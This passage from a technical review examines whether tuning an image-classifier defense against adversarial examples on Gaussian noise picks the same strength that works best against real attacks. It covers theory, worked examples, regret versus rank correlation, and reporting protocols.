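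The ranking of settings under Gaussian noise can match the ranking under one attack but not under another. In experiments by Preble and colleagues, a higher variance of injected noise helped against AutoPGD but could do worse than a lower variance against Square Attack.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect a classifier that makes even a few errors on noisy images to have adversarial examples close to the clean images. This is the main argument for expecting noise and attacks to favour the same setting.

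Take an image at an L2 distance D from a flat decision boundary. By the projection calculation, noise carries the image across with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10 the noise is about 5.5 long, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

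If the boundary is flat at every strength setting, a lower error rate at a fixed σ means a greater distance, so ranking the settings by their error rate under noise gives the right order for that image. This distance is to the nearest error of the whole defended system, which is what an adaptive attacker looks for. A transfer attack follows the undefended classifier's gradients and may end up elsewhere, so the formula is less useful for predicting its success.

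Averaging over several images can make noise and attacks favour different settings, even when every boundary is flat. Suppose one setting puts the boundary 0.8 from one image and 0.1 from another, while a second setting puts it 0.3 from both. Under noise with σ = 0.5, the first setting has an average accuracy of 76.2% and the second 72.6%. Against an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, the first setting protects one image and the second protects both.

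Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained classifier, whose boundaries were farther away than predicted, deviated most.

The formula can fit a single image poorly. In one ImageNet example, a classifier labelled a panda photograph as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of copies with noise at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

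*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also gives evidence against treating the network as linear. It reports significantly more non-linearity in the direction of an FGSM attack than in a random direction. This doesn't contradict the distance measurements, because a network's scores can bend many times on the way to a nearly flat boundary. But it means that a network's behaviour under random noise may be a poor guide to how it behaves in the direction an attacker would choose.

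Ford and colleagues also use the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever defense is used. The theorem gives no minimum distance, so a low error rate in noise allows robustness but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also applies to attacks on noisy images, not clean ones.

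### A better warning sign than a tuner

A defense that really moves the boundary farther away should usually reduce errors in noise too. Ford and colleagues checked this on published ImageNet defenses that later attacks had defeated, including JPEG compression, random resizing and pixel deflection. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, while a classifier trained on noisy images did much better. The researchers conclude that the designers could have learned from a noise test that their defenses relied on *gradient masking*, which hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the errors.

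This comparison is between defenses, not between strengths of one defense. Prakash and colleagues had found that pixel deflection worked well against all six attacks they tested. A designer who found that no strength of it helped on noise would have turned it off. That makes sense against an attacker who can defeat the defense, but it gives up protection against one who doesn't know about it.

The warning can also be a false alarm. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST classifier was less accurate in noise than an ordinary one (78.2% versus 96.9% at σ = 0.3). The adversarially trained classifier appears to resist small L∞ changes by thresholding each pixel to black or white. Its decision boundary is far from flat, so it gained robustness to small attacks without gaining accuracy in heavy noise.

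Passing the noise test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained an ImageNet classifier on ten kinds of image damage, including Gaussian noise. They scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean images. This training raised the score on Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.96, but the score against PGD was still only 0.01.

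Adversarial training, by contrast, raised the Gaussian noise score to between 0.91 and 0.96. Laugros and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness independent because adversarial training did not improve the average score over all ten kinds of damage. Their results for Gaussian noise alone fit only one direction of Ford and colleagues' argument, since robustness to attacks brought robustness to noise, but not the reverse.

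Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry when they compared 229 trained models in *PRBench*. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for one network design. KL-PGD, CLP and ALP are variants of adversarial training. The values in the noise column are estimates, calculated by multiplying clean accuracy by the average probability that a correctly classified image remains so under uniform noise of up to 0.1.

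| Training | Clean accuracy | Estimated accuracy in noise | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 58.5% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 77.5% | 0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 84.5% | 44.77% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 81.0% | 46.34% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 78.4% | 49.05% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 70.4% | 48.41% |

The noise test correctly ranks all four adversarially trained classifiers above the ordinary one, but it is much less useful for choosing among those four. KL-PGD has the highest accuracy in noise but the lowest under AutoAttack, 4.3 points below CLP. The noise order matches the order of clean accuracy, because all four keep at least 95% of their correct labels in noise. The test also ranks the classifier trained on noise above ALP, although AutoAttack defeats that classifier completely and leaves ALP with 48.41% accuracy.

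These are different training methods. For the settings of a single test-time defense, results on noise and under attack could agree more closely, or less closely because neighbouring settings often differ by only a few points.

### Evidence about strength and order

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) is closer to the tuning problem because it varies a strength setting, the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a training budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A designer who tuned on corrupted images would choose the small budget, even though larger budgets give more robustness to attacks.

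They agree with Ford and colleagues that the two kinds of robustness are related. They argue that the best strengths differ because stronger adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and past some point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted images. The same could happen with a purifier if over-correction starts at a lower strength on noisy images than on attacked ones.

They also found that a classifier can fit one noise level too closely. A network trained only on images with noise at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss near that level and a higher loss on images with less noise. Good average performance at one noise level therefore doesn't rule out errors closer to the original image, where an attacker would look.

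Rankings can differ even between kinds of random damage. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) evaluated all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard collection of small designs. The networks' ranking on one kind of corruption was mostly unrelated to their ranking on another. Rankings agreed more across budgets of the same attack than across different attacks. Agreement may be easier to get among the settings of one defense, because they often vary only in strength, while architectures can vary in many ways at once.

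The best strength for noise is more likely to match the best strength for attacks when a defense removes high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both make classifiers much more robust to high-frequency changes and less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. A smoothing filter has a similar tradeoff, though the best blur for noise may still be heavier than the best blur for an attack.

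### A model with many weak features

A small invented model shows how noise and an attack can put the same settings in opposite orders. A classifier adds one strong feature a to 100 weak features b₁, …, b₁₀₀, each multiplied by a weight t:

score = a + t · (b₁ + … + b₁₀₀).

The classifier gives the correct label when the score is positive. For the correct class, a has a mean of 1 and each weak feature has a mean of 0.1. The undefended classifier gives the weak features a weight of t = 0.1. A defense of strength s reduces this weight to t = 0.1 × (1 − s), so s = 0 is no defense and s = 1 removes the weak features.

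Consider an input with every feature at its mean. Its score is 1 + 10t, and Gaussian noise of level σ on every feature adds a random error with standard deviation σ√(1 + 100t²). Accuracy in noise depends on the ratio of the two:

(1 + 10t) / (σ√(1 + 100t²)).

This ratio is highest at t = 0.1. The noise level σ only divides the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which t is best. A designer who tunes on noise would therefore choose no defense, whatever the noise level.

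An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 lowers every feature by 0.3. This reduces the score by 0.3 × (1 + 100t), to 0.7 − 20t. The label stays correct only if t is below 0.035, which requires a strength s above 0.65. Tuning on noise selects s = 0, where the score is −1.3 and the attack succeeds.

| Strength s | Accuracy in noise, σ = 1 | L2 budget needed to change the label | L∞ budget needed to change the label |
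|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 88.0% | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The boundary is perfectly flat here, so Ford and colleagues' formula holds exactly, and testing on noise ranks the settings correctly for L2 attacks. The ranking is reversed for L∞ attacks because the formula gives an L2 distance, and changing t changes how that distance relates to the L∞ budget an attacker needs.

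The reversal happens because random errors on many features partly cancel, while an attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction. Noise of level σ changes the sum of the 100 weak features by about 10σ, but an L∞ attack with budget ε changes it by 100ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes this point about linear models in general, where an attack's effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny. Using many weak features therefore helps under noise, because their useful parts add up faster than their errors, but under an L∞ attack each weak feature gives the attacker another way to lower the score.

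The result changes if the weak features have a mean of 0 instead of 0.1, because they then carry no information about the class and contribute only error. The ratio under noise becomes 1/(σ√(1 + 100t²)) and the score under attack becomes 0.7 − 30t. Both are highest at t = 0, so a designer tuning on noise would choose s = 1, which is also the best setting under attack.

With a mean of 0.05, the best strength on noise is 0.5, but withstanding the attack requires a strength above 0.72. Tuning on noise would therefore turn the defense on but leave it too weak.

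*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves results that match both columns of budgets. The results cover two classes whose features have opposite means and equal Gaussian noise. If the classes are equally common, the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors is also the best possible against L2 attacks. For L∞ attacks, the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each feature's mean and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.3, it would ignore all 100 weak features in the example.

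Even for L2 attacks, the agreement depends on the classes being equally common. When one class is more common, the best score cut-off under attack differs from the best one without an attack, so no classifier is optimal for both.

### When removing weak features costs clean accuracy

In the invented model, removing the weak features does not harm an unattacked input at its mean. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar model in which removing them does harm. The strong feature in that model is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the d weak features has a mean of η in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1.

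With d = 100 and η = 0.3, a classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate on clean inputs. An L∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.6 moves each weak feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.3 for the correct class, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 can't change the sign of a value of +1 or −1.

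With extra Gaussian noise (σ = 1) on every feature, averaging the weak features again does better, with 98.3% accuracy against 80.7% for the strong feature alone. A designer who chose between them on noisy inputs would pick the weak features, which fail under attack, and the selection regret would be almost 95 points.

The clean-accuracy floor can rule out the better setting before any noise test is run. For this model, Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against attacks with a budget of 2η or more. A floor of 95% therefore limits robust accuracy to 95%, a floor of 96% limits it to 76%, and a floor of 99% limits it to 19%.

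Weak but useful features also exist outside such models. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier for MNIST digits gives weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gives no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard datasets commonly contain features that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to change. A defense that suppresses such features can therefore lower accuracy on noisy images at the settings that help most against an L∞ attack.

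## How to test whether noise is a valid proxy

Theory can rarely predict whether the best strength against noise will also be the best against attacks. A designer can find out by running real attacks at every candidate strength and comparing the results with the noise curve. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give different answers.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a purifier has five candidate settings, and the designer measures its accuracy at each one on noisy images and against two attacks.

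| Iterations | Noise | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 62% | 30% | **42%** |
| 4 | 70% | **48%** | 38% |
| 8 | **73%** | 44% | 20% |
| 16 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Tuning on noise gives 8 iterations. The selection regret, or accuracy lost by this choice, is 48 − 44 = 4 points against A and 42 − 20 = 22 points against B.

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's correlation. The designer ranks the n settings under noise and again under the attack, takes the difference d between each setting's two ranks, and computes

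ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Against A, only 4 and 8 iterations swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Against B, Σd² = 14 and ρ = 0.3.

### What a high correlation can hide

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the settings. If accuracy against A at 4 iterations were 78% instead of 48%, the order would stay the same and ρ would still be 0.9, but the regret would be 34 points.

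The regret can also be zero when the correlation is low. If an attack, like the noise, ranked 8 iterations best but reversed the noise order of the other four settings, both ρ and the regret would be 0. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) notes more generally that reordering the losing candidates changes the correlation but not the regret, and treats the two measures as complementary.

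Research on *domain generalisation* has studied a similar problem experimentally. A classifier trains on some kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and then has to classify a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Its designer has to choose settings without seeing the target data, much as the designer of a defense has to choose its strength without seeing the attack.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared three proxies on eight such tasks, with 64 candidate configurations in each. *Pooled validation* scores a configuration on held-out images from the training domains. *Leave-one-domain-out* validation leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, tests on the one left out, and averages the scores. The third proxy subtracts the standard deviation of those scores from their average, to favour configurations that perform consistently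 across domains.

| Proxy | Average Spearman correlation | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.874 | 0.943 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 0.824 | 2.063 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out, minus standard deviation | 0.747 | 1.161 points |

The proxy with the lowest correlation had slightly more than half the regret of the proxy with the next-lowest. Zaveri explains that a proxy can rank the clearly poor configurations correctly and still reverse a few strong ones. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) shows the same pattern in network designs, whose rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree well among the worst designs but differ among the best.

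A low correlation can also be harmless. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that rank agreement gets worse when all the settings perform about equally well. In that case the order is mostly due to chance, and choosing the wrong setting makes little difference to performance.

### Why five settings are weak evidence

There are 120 ways to order five settings. If the attack's order were random, ρ would be 0.9 or higher in 5 of them (4%) and 0.3 or higher in 41 (34%). The agreement with A is therefore barely significant.

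However, a random order is the wrong baseline, because accuracy under attack tends to rise and then fall as strength increases and is usually lowest with the defense off. Only eight orders of the five settings fit this pattern. Four of them have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the noise curve, and the lowest correlation among the eight is 0.3, which is attack B's. A designer who finds ρ = 0.9 has therefore learned little more than that both curves rise and then fall.

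Testing every number of iterations from 0 to 16 would locate the peaks more precisely, but it wouldn't provide 17 independent observations, because neighbouring settings produce nearly the same errors. Adding different kinds of attack helps more, though PGD at three budgets is closer to one attack than to three. Zaveri similarly doesn't count five training runs on each of 14 target domains as 70 independent results.

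### Regret, one attack at a time

Regret measures what the designer cares about, but it can depend on a few images. With 500 test images, the 3-point gap between 4 and 8 iterations on noise is 15 images. If another sample reversed that gap, the designer would choose 4 iterations based on noise. The regret would fall from 4 points to 0 against A and from 22 to 4 against B, while ρ for B would rise only from 0.3 to 0.4. To show this uncertainty, the designer can resample the images many times, repeat the choice on each sample and report the range of regrets.

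Averaging regret over attacks hides conflicts between them. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 15 learning rates (training step sizes) and attacked each with a transfer attack and with Square Attack. For a single classifier, the learning rates that gave the most robustness to each attack were at opposite ends of the range.

| Learning rate | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, Square Attack |
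|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 (best against transfer) | 49% | 15% |
| 0.0008 | 39% | 21% |
| 0.08 (best against Square Attack) | 0% | 29% |

A designer who tuned on Square Attack would have a regret of 49 points against the transfer attack. The best compromise is a rate of 0.0008, with regrets of 10 and 8 points, since every other rate has a regret of more than 10 points on one of the attacks. No single setting can avoid all regret when attacks conflict like this, so a proxy's worst regret should be compared with that of the best compromise. In the invented example, using 4 iterations loses nothing against A and 4 points against B, so most of the 22 points lost against B by tuning on noise are avoidable.

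The attack used to measure regret also has to be strong at every setting. If one setting looks best only because gradient masking weakens the attack there, tuning on noise will seem to have failed when it leads to a different setting.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which studies using small models to choose training data for large ones, uses a more forgiving measure called *top-k regret*, the loss that remains after trying the proxy's k best choices and keeping the best. With k = 2, the two best choices on noise are 8 and 4 iterations, and the regret falls to 0 against A and 4 against B. This is the right measure for a designer who uses noise only to make a shortlist, but the designer must then run an attack to choose from it.

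### Leaving out whole attack families

A proxy that works for several versions of PGD may fail for patches or blurs, so the test should hold out whole families of attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) assembles six attacks for this purpose. One limits the L1 norm, one warps the image, one alters its JPEG encoding, and three add fog, snow or striped patterns where they do the most harm. A classifier's score against each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy that adversarial training against that attack can achieve.

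They used these attacks on ImageNet classifiers trained against L∞ or L2 attacks at various budgets. Among the L∞ classifiers, the one trained at a budget of 16 scored highest on L∞ attacks, with 89.1, but averaged only 37.5 on the six held-back attacks. The one trained at a budget of 4 averaged 42.3 on those six, so choosing by the L∞ score had a regret of 4.8 points. Among the L2 classifiers, the one with the best L2 score also did best on the six, so the familiar attack was a good proxy only for the L2 classifiers.

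Gaussian noise belongs to no attack family, but the designer still has to choose σ, the score and a rule for ties. To test those choices, the designer can tune them on all attack families but one, measure the regret on the one left out, and repeat for each family. Zaveri ran a similar check with four image datasets, picking the selection rule that worked best on three and testing it on the fourth. Compared with pooled validation, accuracy changed by −1.86, +0.20, +0.21 and −0.25 points, an average loss of about 0.4 points.

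### Other noise levels and other proxies

Tuning the defense at several values of σ shows whether the chosen strength depends on the guessed noise level. If tuning at σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gives 8 iterations each time, the guess matters little. The choice can still be wrong at every level, as in the invented model with 100 weak features, where tuning on noise turned the defense off for any σ.

Noise should also do better than simpler or cheaper alternatives. Each comparison answers a different question.

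| Alternative proxy | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Whether the bell shape of the noise matters |
| Random-sign noise, which moves every value up or down by ε | Whether matching the size of an L∞ attack helps when the direction is random |
| Blur | Whether any damage to the image would give the same setting |
| A weak attack, such as FGSM | Whether a direction that causes errors matters |
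| No proxy: a random or middle setting | Whether the tuning was worth doing |

If different kinds of random noise lead to the same setting, that is only weak evidence that noise is a valid proxy for attacks. Uniform noise between −σ√3 and σ√3 and random-sign noise with ε = σ both have the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise of level σ. In most directions, their components are also almost Gaussian and have the same typical size. Tuning on any of the three should therefore usually give the same setting, whether or not that setting suits an attack.

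A weak attack can be a poor proxy too. Jung and colleagues searched their collection of networks for the design with the highest clean accuracy, and again for the one with the highest accuracy under FGSM. They then tested the chosen designs against other attacks at the same L∞ budget of 1/255. These are the results of their most successful search method.

| Test attack | Best design available | Chosen on clean accuracy | Chosen on FGSM |
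|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.24% | 63.95% | 69.10% |
| PGD | 58.85% | 41.17% | 48.27% |
| AutoPGD | 54.02% | 18.74% | 23.18% |
| Square Attack | 73.61% | 69.59% | 69.47% |

Choosing the defense's strength on FGSM works almost perfectly against FGSM itself but has a regret of almost 31 points against AutoPGD. FGSM is still a better proxy than clean accuracy for PGD and AutoPGD. Noise would have to beat both FGSM and clean accuracy to be worth using to set the strength.

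Choosing a setting without any proxy can work better than choosing it on noise. In the invented example, a setting picked at random gives an average accuracy of 31.6% against A and 22.8% against B. The setting chosen on noise gives 44% and 20%, so it does worse than a random pick against B. Choosing the middle setting on the list, 4 iterations, would give higher accuracy than the noise choice against both attacks.

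Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, studied methods that update a classifier on unlabelled images while it is in use. They compared five proxies for choosing settings with a baseline setting of median accuracy, over 30 combinations of method and dataset. Only one proxy matched or beat the baseline in more than half of the combinations, succeeding in 22 of the 30. It chose settings by their accuracy on a different, labelled dataset of corrupted images, which makes it the most similar of the five to tuning on noise.

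That proxy failed when Cygert and colleagues made the stream of test images ten times longer. One method reached 28.68% accuracy with the setting chosen using the proxy, against 60.36% with the best setting. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) also used one kind of altered image to make choices for another, selecting among measures that predict how well a model will generalise. On one of its targets, this beat choosing at random but did not consistently beat choosing based on clean data.

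### Comparing features and spectra

Comparing noise and attacks directly takes less work. The designer can measure how far and in which direction each moves the classifier's internal features, or compare the frequency spectra of the two perturbations. This can help explain why noise worked or failed as a proxy, but it doesn't measure how well a strength set on noise suits attacks. Preble and colleagues' results suggest that two perturbations may affect a network in similar ways and still need different strengths.

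The comparison can also change with the setting. When Attias and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled their networks, they found relatively more low frequencies in the perturbations for networks trained with their penalty than in those for ordinary networks. An attacker who responds to a defense may likewise move to frequencies that the defense doesn't remove, so a spectrum measured on the undefended classifier may no longer apply once the defense is running. The designer should repeat the comparison at each candidate setting, using attacks computed through the defense.

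A proxy that resembles the real task can still be a poor one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard set of tests covering seven datasets. With ordinary training, accuracy on unseen domains averaged 67.0% when settings were chosen by pooled validation and 63.8% when they were chosen by leave-one-domain-out, even though leave-one-domain-out looks more like deployment on a new domain. Most of that gap comes from a single dataset of coloured digits, where the figures were 52.0% and 34.2%. On the other six, leave-one-domain-out was equal or slightly worse.

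### Does testing the proxy make the attacks known?

Tuning on noise is meant to keep attacks from influencing the defense's settings. But if a designer sees the settings chosen on noise fail against attack B and changes σ until the defense succeeds, the defense has been tuned on a known attack.

The designer should split the attacks into two groups before running any of them. The designer uses *acceptance attacks* to decide whether the noise procedure is good enough to use, and these count as known from then on. *Report attacks* come from other families and stay unused until the designer has frozen every setting, so only their results are evidence about unseen attacks.

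Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar images have used the same separation. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warn in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that results look too good when the same dataset supplies the unfamiliar images for both tuning and testing. They tuned each detector on one dataset of unfamiliar images, tested it on another, and cycled through the possible combinations. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) similarly requires that the unfamiliar images used for tuning share no categories with those used for testing.

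Zaveri shows why the second group is necessary. After studying the full results on two datasets, he designed a rule that keeps the 16 best configurations by pooled validation and picks the most consistent of them. He then tested the rule, unchanged, on 14 target domains from two new datasets. Its choice was more consistent than pooled validation's in all 14 cases, by the rule's own measure, but more accurate on the target in only five. The average gain in accuracy was 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960.

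The separation answers only part of the objection, because each evaluation on the acceptance attacks gives them some influence over the defense. Using them once to accept or reject the noise procedure gives them little influence, but trying 20 values of σ and keeping the best is close to tuning on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz face the same problem when they choose settings on the target domain, which they call *oracle selection*. They allow 20 such queries per algorithm, but they don't accept the results as a valid benchmark and ask researchers to label them clearly.

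A designer who has acceptance attacks could also tune on them directly. In the invented example, tuning on attack A gives 4 iterations, with a regret of 4 points against B, compared with 22 for tuning on noise. Noise is worth using only if, against the report attacks, it does better than direct tuning or nearly as well with much less work. Validating the procedure on one classifier and reusing it on similar ones without new attacks would reduce the work, but this assumes the agreement also holds for them.

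A designer who knows from the published literature that patches defeat a certain purifier may avoid that purifier without ever running a patch attack. An attack that nobody has invented yet can't be in either group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the corresponding assumption in their field, that training data resemble future data in some particular way, can't be tested. Good results on report attacks make it more plausible that noise will be a valid proxy for the next attack, but they can't prove it.

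### What to report

A designer who tunes on noise can make the choice checkable by following six steps:

1. Before running any attack, write down the candidate settings, the clean-accuracy floor, the values of σ, the score, the rule for ties and the largest acceptable regret. Assign each attack family to acceptance or report.
2. Choose a setting with noise and with each alternative proxy, and record all the choices.
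3. Run the acceptance attacks at every candidate setting. If the regret is too large, report that the noise procedure failed. If σ or anything else changes as a result, report how many versions were tried.
4. Freeze the setting, then run the report attacks. To calculate regret, run them at the other settings too, but change nothing afterwards.
5. For each attack, give the whole accuracy curve, the regret with its uncertainty and the rank correlation. State the budget, and whether the attacker computed the perturbation through the defense. Include clean accuracy and the results for the alternative proxies.
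6. Label the best setting for each report attack as an oracle result, and don't present its accuracy as the defense's own.

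## Other ways to set strength without knowing the attack

A designer who doubts that tuning on noise gives the right strength can still avoid tuning on a known attack. They can use clean images alone to set a limit, use theory to estimate a value, have the defense adjust its strength for each image, or tune on attacks they make themselves. The table compares the practical options with a constant strength tuned on noise.

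| Method | What the designer needs | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tuned on noise | Labelled clean images and a noise level | One run of the defense per setting | Noise and the attack favour different strengths |
| Strongest setting within a clean-accuracy allowance | Labelled clean images and an allowance | One run of the defense per setting | The right allowance depends on the attack |
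| Thresholds from clean statistics | Clean images, without labels | One pass over the clean images | Clean and attacked images give similar statistics |
| Strength chosen for each image | A signal that grows with the perturbation, and usually attacks to calibrate it | More computation on every image | The signal misjudges the image |
| Tuning on self-made attacks | A guess at the kind of attack | An attack for every test | The real attack is of another kind |

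The main comparisons in the studies below don't include a constant tuned on noise, so they can't show which method has the lowest selection regret.

### Spending a clean-accuracy allowance

The simplest rule is to use the strongest setting that keeps clean accuracy at or above the floor c. This requires no altered images, but it assumes that increasing the strength keeps helping against attacks until clean accuracy falls to c.

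Choosing how much loss of clean accuracy to allow is then as hard as choosing the strength. In the simple model of under- and over-correction, where clean accuracy at strength s is e^(−s/20), the best strength against the easier attack lowers clean accuracy by 14%, and the best strength against the harder one lowers it by 30%. A designer who allowed a loss of only 5% would choose a strength of about 1.0. This would give 61% accuracy against the easier attack and 21% against the harder one, compared with 82% and 58% at the best strength for each.

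Allowing too much error on unaltered recordings can also weaken the defense. In Bai and colleagues' speaker-verification tests, a designer who let this error rise by up to two points would choose one timestep of AudioPure, the best of the three settings tried. A designer who allowed six points would choose three timesteps, and the error under attack would be 7.00% instead of 3.85%. Tuning on noise might avoid this mistake, because accuracy on noisy inputs can also peak and then fall. Clean accuracy measures only over-correction, so it can't show when the defense is already strong enough.

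The rule fails for a defense that first checks whether an image looks attacked, as the counterattack of Xing and colleagues does. Most clean images then skip the correction, so its strength hardly affects clean accuracy, and the rule may pick the strongest candidate on the list.

### Thresholds from clean statistics

A defense can also use clean images to decide when to stop. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy of the classifier's output, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. The classifier is usually right about clean images with low entropy, but attacked images often have both low entropy and a wrong label.

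The REAL defense changes the image in two stages. The first raises the entropy of the classifier's prediction to reduce confidence in the wrong label, and the second lowers it to make the prediction more confident. Both stages also reduce the loss on an auxiliary task that the network learned alongside classification, such as reconstructing the image.

The stopping rule uses the average entropy and the average auxiliary loss of clean images. An image below both averages goes straight to the classifier. For any other image, REAL repeats the two stages until one of these things happens:

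- both values fall below their averages;
- the auxiliary loss falls below its average and the predicted label has changed;
- the defense reaches its maximum number of rounds.

Computing the averages requires neither labels nor attacks, but the averages don't determine the maximum number of rounds, the step size or the weight of the entropy terms. Some clean images lie above the averages, so the defense alters images that need no correction.

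Ma and colleagues added REAL to SOAP, an existing defense that changes the image to reduce only the auxiliary loss. The last column gives accuracy against the most damaging of seven attacks.

| Dataset and auxiliary task | Clean accuracy, SOAP → with REAL | Accuracy against the worst attack, SOAP → with REAL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reconstruction | 97.56% → 97.39% | 55.62% → 91.63% |
| CIFAR-10, consistent labels | 84.07% → 78.82% | 51.02% → 58.29% |
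| CIFAR-10, reconstruction | 78.10% → 67.77% | 17.29% → 31.52% |

They dropped the threshold check for reconstruction on CIFAR-10 because clean and attacked images had overlapping auxiliary losses. That version lost about ten points of clean accuracy, twice as much as the version with consistent labels, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. The overlap shows that a designer can compute thresholds from clean statistics but needs attacked images to find out whether those thresholds separate clean images from attacked ones. Ma and colleagues also found the low-entropy pattern by examining seven kinds of attack, so the design of REAL draws on known attacks even if its thresholds don't.

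### What diffusion theory leaves to tuning

The theory behind DiffPure explains why adding noise helps, and it might seem to supply the timestep t* as well. Nie and colleagues consider the distribution p of clean images and the distribution q of attacked ones. After the defense has added noise up to time t, these become p_t and q_t. The KL divergence between them never increases with t:

∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0.

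The proof shows that the divergence falls at a rate proportional to the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-densities. This quantity is zero only if the distributions match. So for any tolerance, there is a smallest t* at which the divergence between the noisy distributions is within that tolerance. A denoiser that works on noisy clean images should then also work on noisy attacked ones. *LoRID* (2024) proves a similar result for diffusion models that add noise in discrete steps.

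The theorem doesn't give the value of t*, because that depends on q and so on the attack. A simple case shows how. For a single image with a fixed perturbation δ, DiffPure's mixture √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise is Gaussian with or without the attack, and the divergence between the two versions is

KL = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)).

To keep this at a fixed tolerance, the ratio (1 − α)/α has to grow in proportion to ‖δ‖², so doubling the length of the perturbation quadruples the required ratio. The divergence between the full distributions is at most the average of these single-image values, so less noise may be enough, but how much less also depends on the attack.

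The theorem also covers only the benefit of noise. The divergence keeps falling all the way to t = 1, where almost nothing of the image remains. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), which introduced AudioPure, proves the same theorem for sound and also leaves the number of steps to the designer. Nie and colleagues report that purification time is proportional to the timestep, so more steps also take longer.

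*ADBM* (2024) tries to avoid assuming that the two noisy distributions are close. It builds a denoising process that leads directly from noisy attacked images to clean ones. Learning this process requires some model of what attacked images look like, so the method still depends on knowledge of attacks, but at the learning stage.

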